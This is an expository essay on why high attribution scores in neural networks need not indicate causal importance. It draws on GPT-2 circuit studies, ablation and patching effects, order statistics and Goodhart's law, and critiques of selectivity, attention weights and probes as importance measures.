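# Mistaking high attribution for importance when analysing neural networks

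## What attribution scores measure and what "important" can mean

Attribution gives each part of a neural network, its input or its training data a number that represents that part's share in an output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the branch that deals with internal parts component attribution. A component can be a neuron, an attention head, a layer or some larger piece, and its number is an attribution score. Nobody designed a trained network part by part, and a language model has far too many parts for anyone to study each one closely, so researchers score them all and start with the highest-scoring ones.

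A component's importance is how much the output changes when somebody alters that component. Attribution scores measure something different, so the components with the highest scores aren't necessarily the most important, and some can have very little importance.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, encountered this problem in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers). They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", and searched for the heads that push the output towards the right name. They found three that stood out, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head. On average, 59% of these heads' attention fell on the right name. When the researchers simulated a head putting all its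 attention on a given name, that name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time for these three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They named the three Name Mover Heads. Yet knocking out all three at once reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%.

The scores were correct that those three heads pushed most strongly towards "Mary" in the undisturbed model. When they were removed, heads that had contributed little before pushed towards "Mary" instead. Two heads that had pushed against the right name also did so less, and one of them, 10.7, began to push towards it. The mistake was to infer that the output depended on the three heads because they contributed most.

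### How a transformer adds up its output

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of 768 numbers, at each token's position. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. The running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it in a form equivalent to

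h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h₀ is the vector the model starts with. Attn is the summed output of a layer's attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP is the output of a block that works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding its opposite.

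At the last position, the model converts the finished sum into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. For the Mary-and-John exercise, which researchers call the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

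A logit is the projection of the residual stream onto a direction that belongs to the token, so the difference between two logits is also a projection. A family of attribution scores relies on the fact that the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections. In a walk-through on eight prompts in the documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, the projection and the model's own output both give a logit difference of 3.552.

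Neurons make awkward units for this sort of analysis, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the activations as

h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

with b a constant and nearly all the z's equal to zero on any one input. Each unit i is a latent, with an activation zᵢ and a fixed direction fᵢ. A latent adds zᵢfᵢ to the sum just as a head adds its output, so researchers can score latents in the same ways as heads, apart from whatever error the approximation leaves.

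### Association, accounting and estimation

People use "attribution" for three measurements that have little to do with one another.

To measure association, the analyst compares a component's activity on inputs where the behaviour occurs with its activity on inputs where it doesn't, and ranks components by the difference. For example, a latent that is active whenever a name appears for the second time will be active on every indirect-object prompt. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on nearly all of these prompts, so the association looks strong. It would look just as strong if no later layer used the latent. Of the three, only association is correlational in the strict sense. Barez and colleagues accordingly count probes (small classifiers that predict a property from activations) as correlational until somebody adds an intervention.

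Accounting splits a sum that really does make up the output. If o is what a component adds at the last position, d the direction for "Mary" minus the direction for "John", and σ the model's final rescaling factor, the component's share of the logit difference is

share = (o · d) / σ

and the shares of all the components, the starting vector included, add up to the total, give or take a constant. This is direct logit attribution. In the TransformerLens walk-through, heads 9.6 and 9.9 come out on top, while 10.7 and 11.10 have large negative shares; head 10.7 by itself makes the wrong name about seven times as likely. (Negative shares also mean that the positive ones can add up to more than the whole, so I would not lean on a statement that a head supplies such-and-such a percentage of the answer.)

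A component's share is exact for the run it was computed on. It is also more than a correlation, because it can be read causally as a direct effect, as the next part shows. It does not measure how the rest of the network would react if the component were different.

Estimation tries to supply that information cheaply. Altering every component in turn costs at least one run of the model each, whereas a backward pass yields the slope of the output with respect to all of them together. Multiply the slope by the size of the intended change, and the result predicts the effect:

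predicted change = (new value − present value) × slope

The slope includes every route from the component to the output, including those through later layers, so the score is an estimate of the total effect, though not necessarily a close one. Even the sign of the score can be confusing. In a forum comment on one such analysis, Xander Davies pointed out that it multiplied the component's present value by the slope and called the result an approximation of setting the component to zero. Setting the component to zero changes it by minus its present value, so the sign should be flipped. Heads that work against the right name had negative scores, although removing them helps. Davies later added that the right sign depends on whether one means to estimate zero ablation or "importance". Sorting components from highest to lowest score gives opposite orders under the two signs.

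Zhang and colleagues also count directly altering a component as attribution, including the method Wang and colleagues used to find their three heads. The score is then a measured effect, and the only open question is which effect it measures.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

Causal inference has a notation for this, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) applies to language models. Let Y(x) be the output measure on input x, C a component, c its natural value on x and c′ a replacement. Writing do(C = c′) means running the model with C forced to c′, regardless of its inputs. Let M be all the later components, m their natural values and m′ the values they take when C is forced to c′.

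- Total effect: Y(x | do(C = c′)) − Y(x). Everything downstream reacts freely.
- Direct effect: Y(x | do(C = c′, M = m)) − Y(x). Everything downstream stays frozen.
- Indirect effect: Y(x | do(C = c, M = m′)) − Y(x). The component keeps its natural value and only the reactions go through.

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes a transformer's logits as W(c + R(c)), where c is a component's output, W is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and R(c) is everything that the later computation contributes. With the final rescaling held fixed, changing c to c′ changes the logits by the sum of a direct effect, W(c′ − c), and an indirect effect, W(R(c′) − R(c)). If c′ is zero, the direct effect is the component's accounting share with its sign reversed.

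McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how much direct and total effect can differ. Let x equal some input u, and let the output be y = x + f. Suppose first that f = −x, so that a later part of the network always erases x. Setting x to zero then has a direct effect of −u, an indirect effect of +u and a total effect of zero. Now suppose that f is zero when x has its natural value and becomes u when someone changes x, which is self-repair. The three effects are the same as before, so we can't use them alone to distinguish this network, where x is normally the entire source of y, from the first, where x never influences y. Real models show milder versions of both behaviours, and McGrath and colleagues found that direct and total effect agree poorly in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

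A component can also be important without having a large direct effect. Only a component at the last position can directly affect the next token. The heads in GPT-2 small that detect the repeated "John" work at the position of the second "John", so their direct effect is zero. Their output reaches the answer through four heads in layers 7 and 8, which reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to the repeated name. None of these four heads has a large direct effect either, but when Wang and colleagues gave them the values they take when the two names swap roles, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16.

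The meaning of "direct effect" depends on which components the experimenter freezes. McGrath and colleagues froze everything except the component being studied. Wang and colleagues froze the other attention heads but let the MLPs respond, so their direct effect includes some MLP responses that the stricter definition excludes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Each way of altering a component amounts to a choice of c′. Ablation replaces the component's output with zero, with its average over some set of inputs, or with its value on another input (a later section deals with how to choose). Activation patching copies a value from a run on one input into a run on another. In the TransformerLens example the clean prompt ends with John giving something and the corrupted prompt with Mary giving it, which moves the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.55. The analyst runs the corrupted prompt, pastes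 in one activation from the clean run and computes

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

so that 0 means no change and 1 a full return to the clean answer. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the residual stream, turning h into h + αv, where α sets the strength. It need not correspond to any value the model would reach by itself.

These experiments bear on two claims that the word "important" often conflates, that a component is necessary and that it is sufficient. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. They test necessity by ablation and sufficiency by patching from a clean run into a corrupted one. The three Name Mover Heads are not necessary by this definition. The usual reason for such a result is redundancy. Kadem and Zheng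 (2026) observe in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that when two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect.

After a patch, the rest of the model still runs on a prompt that differs from the clean one by a single name. A patch that restores the answer therefore shows that the component is sufficient only given everything the two prompts share, including whatever makes the model expect a name. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues kept a circuit of 26 heads, replaced the output of every other attention head with an average, and still got 87% of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model (off by 0.1, against 0.46), so a set of components can be sufficient without being complete.

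These experiments produce numbers like 5% and 87% rather than a yes or a no, so somebody has to decide how large a drop counts as "disappears".

### Important for what, under which change?

Put together, the importance of a component is an average:

importance = average over inputs x in D of [ Y(x | do(C = c′)) − Y(x) ]

"Important" has no definite meaning until we specify the replacement c′, the output measure Y and the set of inputs D. Changing any one of them can change the ranking.

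A component's measured importance depends on what replaces its normal output during ablation. Wang and colleagues used each head's average over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary indirect-object sentences would have preserved the fact that a name repeats, which is the information the task depends on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts replacements on a scale. For a pair of prompts, one true statement and one false, it sets a neuron's natural value at +1, its value on the opposite statement at −1 and the midpoint at 0. Where zero or an average falls on this scale depends on the data, so two people who both "ablated the neuron" may have applied different amounts of the same change. The paper credits a single neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 52.7% of the model's true-or-false verdict, but that figure is for a full swap to −1.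 *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) argues that one choice of replacement measures importance better than the others.

Whether a head is important depends just as much on which output the analyst measures. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the average probability it gives the right name is 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports its accuracy on the task as 79.7%. A head that raises the logits of both names equally adds nothing to the logit difference, but it may greatly increase the probability of the right name.

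Wang and colleagues changed the inputs by adding a sentence that mentions the right name a second time, so that both names repeat. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. Wang and colleagues didn't work out what the circuit does on those sentences, and the importance of its heads there is unknown.

Replacing the outputs of GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) with their averages over three-name sentences lowers the model's mean logit difference by 5% on indirect-object sentences built from 15 templates.

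## Why the top of a ranking overstates importance

Wang and colleagues had to knock out their three highest-scoring heads to learn how little those heads mattered. Analyses often stop before this step. An analyst scores every component with a method that takes little compute and picks the ten with the highest scores. They read the inputs on which each component is most active until a label such as "names" or "negation" seems to fit, then report the ten as the parts of the network responsible for the behaviour.

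In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the networks that grade a language model's answers during training, Nadaf (2026) describes a recurring failure in interpretability work, which is to "read off a contribution and report it as if it were a cause". *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) similarly complains that researchers running ablation studies rarely check whether the heads they name beat a suitable comparison or are "just reported as the top of a ranking".

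The main reason to start with attribution scores is that they take far less compute than measuring each component's effect directly. Measuring the effects of k components on n prompts takes on the order of n × k runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. Attribution patching, the usual gradient method, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 100 prompt pairs, direct measurement takes 14,400 runs, while attribution patching takes 300 passes. One layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, and measuring them all on 100 prompts would take over 1.4 million runs. The largest models may have billions of components, and *AtP* (2024) considers the compute needed to measure every one exactly prohibitive. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, calls interventions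 "rigorously causal but computationally intensive".

Testing the top ten on 100 prompts takes only 1,000 runs, so people who skip this step probably do so because a sorted list already looks like a result. If you draw 1,000 random numbers from a normal distribution and sort them, the largest will seem to stand out even though every number is noise. On average, it will be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while the tenth will be only 2.34 above.

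### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

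In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They imagine somebody who wants a high value of a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and keeps whatever has an M above some cutoff. An analyst who keeps the ten highest attribution scores is in the same position, with importance as G and the attribution score as M.

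In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus noise. A component can score high because it is important or because noise raised its score, and the components at the very top usually score high for both reasons. Selecting for the score therefore also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact proxy.

Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise only where it varies randomly between prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that attribution patching tends to misestimate a given component in the same way across a task's prompts, and averaging does not remove that kind of error.

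**Extremal** error can arise because a proxy may relate to its goal differently at extreme values than in the ordinary range. Using a gradient score means assuming that the output responds linearly to a change in the component. A component can get a very high score because the intended change is very large, and the linear assumption is least reliable far from the point where the analyst computed the slope.

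An experiment on Gemma-2-9B partly supports this. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured the exact effects of the highest-scoring neurons in a layer, then corrected all the other scores by the median error they found. On the indirect-object task, this nearly doubled the average error. When they instead took the median from a sample of neurons across all score levels, the correction reduced the error by 17%. The errors at the top of the ranking were evidently unlike those elsewhere, but the researchers warn that a neuron with a large effect doesn't necessarily have a large error.

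In the **causal** case, an intervention on the system breaks the relation between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without anyone learning more. The same can happen with the latent that responds to repeated names. The repetition causes both the latent's activity and the model's right answers, so an analyst who steers with the latent raises its activity without any repeated name, and the answer may not change.

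The analyst had overlooked that the score and the behaviour share a cause. Manheim and Garrabrant class the result of such an oversight as regressional or extremal as long as the analyst only selects components, and as causal once somebody intervenes.

Shared causes can also make a label look better supported than it is. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a search in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for the components that carry a cue from the prompt while the model explains its answer. The 24 highest-scoring components recovered 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect as random ones did. That result isn't enough to label them as the components that carry the cue, because the output measure failed a test designed to distinguish carrying the cue from general importance. The effect was 0.57 standard deviations, and the test required 2. Components that matter for nearly everything the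 model does will score high on such a measure whether or not they carry the cue.

In the adversarial case, a second party with other aims exploits the proxy. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that Slack and colleagues designed to rely on a sensitive feature while keeping that feature from the top of the rankings produced by LIME and SHAP, two popular methods of scoring input features. Something similar can happen without intent to deceive. If a developer trains a network to have a low score on some component, training favours any change that lowers the score, including changes that leave the network's behaviour the same.

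### A ranking of 1,000 components

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that a network has 1,000 components, and that their scores and their importance both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A component with importance 0 is then an average one. If ρ is the correlation between the two, a component with score s has

expected importance = ρ × s

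For the highest score among n components, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation

expected highest score ≈ (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴

which comes to 3.24 for n = 1,000. At a correlation of 0.3, the top scorer's expected importance is therefore 0.3 × 3.24, or about 0.97. Roughly 165 of the 1,000 components are more important than that. There is also a chance of about 16% that the top scorer is less important than the average component. At a correlation of 0.8, its expected importance is about 2.6, which only about five components exceed.

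The overstatement is worse when the score is meant to estimate the effect in the same units. If the score equals the importance plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.3 means that the noise has 3.2 times the standard deviation of the importance. The highest score will be around 10.8, but its component will have a true effect of around 0.97, so the score is too high by a factor of 11. In general, the factor is 1/ρ², or about 1.6 at a correlation of 0.8.

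For a top-ten list, we also need the expected second-highest score, third-highest score and so on. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula for these. The ten highest scores average about 2.65. The table shows the importance these scores imply.

| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the ten highest scorers | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| How many of them are among the ten most important | 0.6 | 3.7 |
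| How many are less important than the average component | 2 | practically none |
| Chance that the first is more important than the tenth | 58% | about 80% |
| Correlation of score and importance within the top 1% | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Length of list that would include nine of the ten most important | about 670 | about 100 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the list is more likely than not to contain none of the ten most important components, and the order within it is almost meaningless. At 0.8, which most people would call a strong correlation, the list still misses six of the ten. In both cases, the listed components are still more important on average than ten picked at random, whose average importance would be 0. The ranking is much better for choosing a hundred candidates to test than for identifying the ten most important components.

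Zhang, Zheng and Wang found something similar in real neurons. They limited themselves to 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, using some on a representative sample of neurons and the rest on those with the highest scores. This was enough to identify nearly all of the ten largest effects.

If the top-scoring component is not the most important one, that is very little evidence against the score. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* works out how strongly two measures must correlate for the highest item on one to have an even chance of being the highest on the other. For 144 items, the number of attention heads in GPT-2 small, the correlation has to be about 0.92. For any fixed correlation below 1, the chance falls towards 1/n as the number of items, n, grows.

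Normal distributions may also make the example too kind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when importance and noise are both normal and independent of each other, the correlation among the selected items goes to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. When the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the importance, the correlation among the top scorers can become negative, and selecting harder does harm. For thick-tailed noise they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

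√(1/ρ² − 1)

This is already 14% at a correlation of 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1%, such as ten components out of 1,000, would take a correlation of 0.99995.

I don't know of a general reason to expect either case in neural networks. Attribution errors can be very concentrated. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang, Zheng and Wang, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. But effects can be concentrated too, which makes the ranking more reliable because a component with a very large effect is likely to rank high despite errors. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the fifth most important component had roughly half the effect of the first.

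### How well real scores track importance

How much the top of a ranking overstates importance depends on how well the scores correlate with measured effects, and published correlations vary widely. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.90 between its scores and the damage from removing components' signals in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) finds rank correlations between gradient scores and ablation effects of 0.72 in transformers that reverse sequences and 0.27 in transformers that sort them. In the two reward models that Nadaf studied, the average rank correlations between direct contributions and patching effects were −0.256 and −0.027. When the correlation is near zero, the top-scoring component is, on average, about as important as one picked at random.

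The correlation also depends on which intervention the attribution score estimates. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 604 classes of connections, few enough to intervene on every one. The intervention replaced a connection's current with its average over other stimuli. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.872 with a gradient score for that same replacement, but 0.126 with a gradient score for setting the current to zero.

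An analyst who skips the interventions can't tell which of these situations they are in. The ranking may happen to be right. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, the attention layer that a gradient-based score had picked out also had the largest effect under patching, but the score alone could not have established this.

### Does Goodhart's law fit?

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Keeping whatever scores above a cutoff is enough optimisation for the regressional and extremal mechanisms, so Goodhart's law applies to an analyst who picks the ten components with the highest attribution scores out of 1,000. "Collapse" is a strong word for the usual case, where those ten are still more important than average, and statisticians would call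 the effect regression to the mean. The law fits better when somebody trains a network, or tunes an attribution method, to produce good scores.

Selection doesn't explain the mistake of somebody who looks at one component, sees a high score and concludes that the behaviour depends on it, because they didn't choose the component for its score. If the score measures association, they have confused association with causation, which would be just as much of a mistake with the component ranked 500th.

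The law also explains little about the Name Mover Heads, because scoring them again on new sentences of the same kind should give similar numbers. Testing on held-out data can reveal that a component ranked first by luck, but not that its score accurately measures something other than importance.

Researchers have also applied Goodhart's law to the metrics that grade explanations. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a valid quality score can stop being valid once it alone determines leaderboard rank. Developers then build systems to score well, and those systems may no longer resemble the ones on which the score was validated. Hsia and colleagues showed that they could inflate scores on two popular sets of metrics without improving the explanations.

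*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) offers some evidence against this view. It describes a search for the explanations that score best on two metrics, and a test of those explanations on four other metrics to check whether the search had merely exploited the first two. The optimised explanations still did well on three of the four, but random explanations scored best on the fourth.

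## Ranking by activity: selectivity, probes, attention weights and activation differences

Selecting the top-ranked components exaggerates their importance whenever the score is imperfect. Scores based on activity have a further weakness, even for components that weren't selected by rank. They show what a component responds to, but not whether later layers use the response.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from neuroscience: a unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Activity reflects only the receptive field. It doesn't even reveal the sign of the effect, since a very active unit may be lowering the output.

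A simplified network makes the gap easy to see. Take a latent with activation a and direction f, and suppose that the later layers are linear and read the residual stream along a fixed direction w. Setting the latent to zero then gives

change in output = −a × (f · w)

Comparing a latent's activation a on inputs with and without some property doesn't measure f · w. A latent that reaches an activation of 40 on every name and 0 on everything else has no effect on the output if its f · w is zero. Removing a latent that only reaches 2 lowers the output by 1 if its f · w is 0.5. Real networks aren't linear, but a latent's effect in them still depends on both its activation and how strongly the output responds to it.

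Interpretability researchers therefore distinguish the information a network encodes from the information it uses. A network can encode more than it uses for any one behaviour. For example, a property can remain detectable in the residual stream long after the last component that used it, unless a later layer cancels it. A language model also predicts many words, so information that is useless for the word under study may help predict another.

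### Selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, carried out an influential early test on three image classifiers. They gave each unit a selectivity,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activity on the class that activates it most and μ_rest its mean activity on all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class gets 0, and a unit that responds to a single class gets 1. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

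In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage done by removing it. In a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a much larger network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues found much the same using mutual information, which accounts for units that carry a little information about every class. The selectivity index gives such units a low value, which might otherwise have explained the result.

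*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objects to measuring importance by overall accuracy, which averages over all classes and so can hide severe damage to one of them. If removing a unit lowered a network's accuracy by 50 percentage points on one ImageNet class and left the other 999 unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by 0.05 points. The paper reports that removing a single unit tends to significantly damage accuracy on a few classes, and that selectivity predicts a unit's importance to specific classes reasonably well. This partly restores the case for using selectivity as a score, although *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that the damaged class is not always the one the unit responds to most.

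Redundancy may also explain the weak correlations. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes work by Amjad and colleagues, who reproduced the result of Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed several together. Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones.

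Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training instead of ablating units. Their networks did not need selective units, and in some cases did better without them. This doesn't settle whether an ordinary trained network depends on the selective units it has, which is what someone ranking units by selectivity wants to know. The early evidence on that question is mixed, and the answer depends on the output measure and on how many units the experimenter removes at once.

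Latents from sparse autoencoders are often easier to interpret than neurons, so selectivity might be a better guide to their importance. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using an autoencoder with 1,024 latents trained on layer 9 at the last position. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one latent had a mean activation of 30 or more when that name was the right answer and 7 or less when it was the repeated, wrong one.

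Munigety then ablated the ten most selective latents one by one. On prompts where a latent's own name was the answer, this lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67, from a baseline of 3.77. On other prompts, the logit difference hardly changed. The latents therefore promote the names they respond to, but only modestly. Ablating the fifteen most selective latents together lowered the mean logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it, and that the network has redundant ways of reaching it.

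The 98% is weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks, because the ten most selective latents belong to ten different names. On a prompt whose answer is "Mary", ablating the ten removes one latent for Mary and nine that barely affect that prompt. Losing about one logit out of nearly four leaves the answer unchanged whether or not anything compensates. A stricter test would remove every latent that responds to Mary and check whether the model could still produce the name.

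Munigety also compared selectivity with causal effect among those ten latents, this time defining selectivity as the ratio of a latent's mean activation when its name is the answer to its mean activation when the name is the wrong one. Five of the ten show the pattern:

| Latent's name | Selectivity ratio | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
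| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

Across all ten latents, the correlation is −0.56, so a list sorted by selectivity would have started with some of the least influential ones. But ten is a very small sample, and ten unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time. The result also depends on the three most selective latents (Sid, Eve and Adam). Among the other seven, the correlation is about +0.5.

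I would therefore not conclude that selective latents matter less. But extreme ratios are uninformative because the ratio divides by the latent's activation when its name is the wrong answer, so it becomes enormous whenever that activation is close to zero. A very high ratio mostly shows that the latent is almost inactive in that case, not how strongly it affects the output when its name is right.

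Munigety found the clearest evidence for the gap between encoding and use by rewording the prompts, so that two people "arrived at" a place and "it was John who handed" something over. All ten latents still responded strongly to their names and still perfectly separated prompts where their name was the answer from prompts without that name. But the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 logits on the original wording, as measured for this comparison, to 0.42. For the Sid latent, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. That latent could still be used to detect whether the model is about to say "Sid", but not to stop the model from saying it.

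The ranking also depended on the names in the prompts. When Munigety tried eight new names, the most active latent for each was one of three that weren't among the original ten.

### Attention weights

Attention weights look even more like importance scores, because they are positive and add up to 1. In the text classifiers at the centre of the early debate, a recurrent network reads a sentence in both directions and produces a vector hₜ for each word. The attention mechanism gives each word a weight αₜ, and the classifier sees only the weighted average,

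h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃ + …

It seems natural to read a large weight as a sign that the word was responsible for the decision.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures for each word: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had a τ of 0.37 with the gradient measure and about 0.3 with the leave-one-out measure. A τ of 0.37 means that two measures agree on which of two randomly chosen words is more important about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a task that separates messages about hockey from those about baseball, the values were between 0.05 and 0.14. The gradient and leave-one-out measures agreed better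 with each other than attention did with either.

Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its attention on the word "waste". They found a set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. An analyst would therefore have attributed the same verdict to a different word depending on which set of weights they saw.

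The same experiments suggest why. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, agreement with the gradient measure on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. A recurrent network mixes information from the surrounding words into every hₜ. The weight on "was" therefore applies to a vector that may also contain the effect of "waste", so moving attention from one word to the other may change little.

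In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained classifiers. Larger weights were associated with larger effects in some ways, but in many cases a ranking by gradients predicted the effects of changing the weights better than their size did. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), they argued that these results don't rule out attention as an explanation in general, and proposed four tests for when it can serve as one. In one test, they trained a model to find alternative attention weights and succeeded, which suggests that attention is not always a faithful explanation. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether attention weights always mislead.

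Most of this evidence comes from recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism. In a transformer with many attention heads, a large weight in one head is even weaker evidence about the output. A head's effect also depends on what it copies from the token it attends to and on what later layers do with the copy. For example, removing the Name Mover Heads hardly changed the output.

### Probes

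A probe that predicts a property well shows that a small classifier can extract that property from the activations, but the model itself may never extract it. Ranking components by probe weight therefore measures their importance to a classifier that the analyst added, rather than to the model. Testing whether the model depends on the same information requires an intervention, such as removing the direction that the probe found and measuring the change in the model's output.

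Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied the scoring of latents through a probe. They gave film reviews to GPT-2 small, rewrote its layer 7 activations as 32,768 latents, and trained two probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A linear probe got 76% of reviews right, and a small neural network that used only 116 of the latents got 74% right. For each probe, they computed three attribution scores for the latents: SHAP, integrated gradients (which averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual input), and the product of slope and activation. They used the probes' weights as a fourth score.

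To measure the effects, they increased each of the 116 latents in turn by an amount matched to its usual activity and recorded how far GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" moved relative to its logit for "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and these effects, separately for size and direction.

| Score | Linear probe, size | Linear probe, direction | Neural probe, size | Neural probe, direction |
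|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Slope × activation | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 | −0.011 | not defined |

(The first three scores are mathematically identical for a linear probe. For the neural probe, the weight score has no sign, so it can't predict a direction.)

The three attribution scores weakly predicted the size of a latent's effect but did not predict its direction. The linear probe's weights predicted almost nothing about the size, but their signs were a fair guide to whether a latent pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". Even the weak correlations are uncertain, because in ten repetitions with random samples of 20 latents each, none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

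For the neural probe, the three attribution scores correlated with one another at between 0.42 and 0.80, much more strongly than with the effects. The scores can agree and still all be wrong about GPT-2, because they share a target, the probe's output, and much of their arithmetic. An analyst who computed all three might therefore mistake their agreement for confirmation.

The attribution methods may have done their own task well despite the low correlations, because the scores explained a probe's output while the test measured the language model's preference between two words. A latent may help a probe recognise a negative review without making GPT-2 any more likely to say "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this test deliberately, because analysts usually want to explain the language model. But the test can't show whether the scores describe the probe badly, or describe it well while the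 probe relies on different latents from GPT-2. Measuring the effects on the probe's output as well would have distinguished these two cases.

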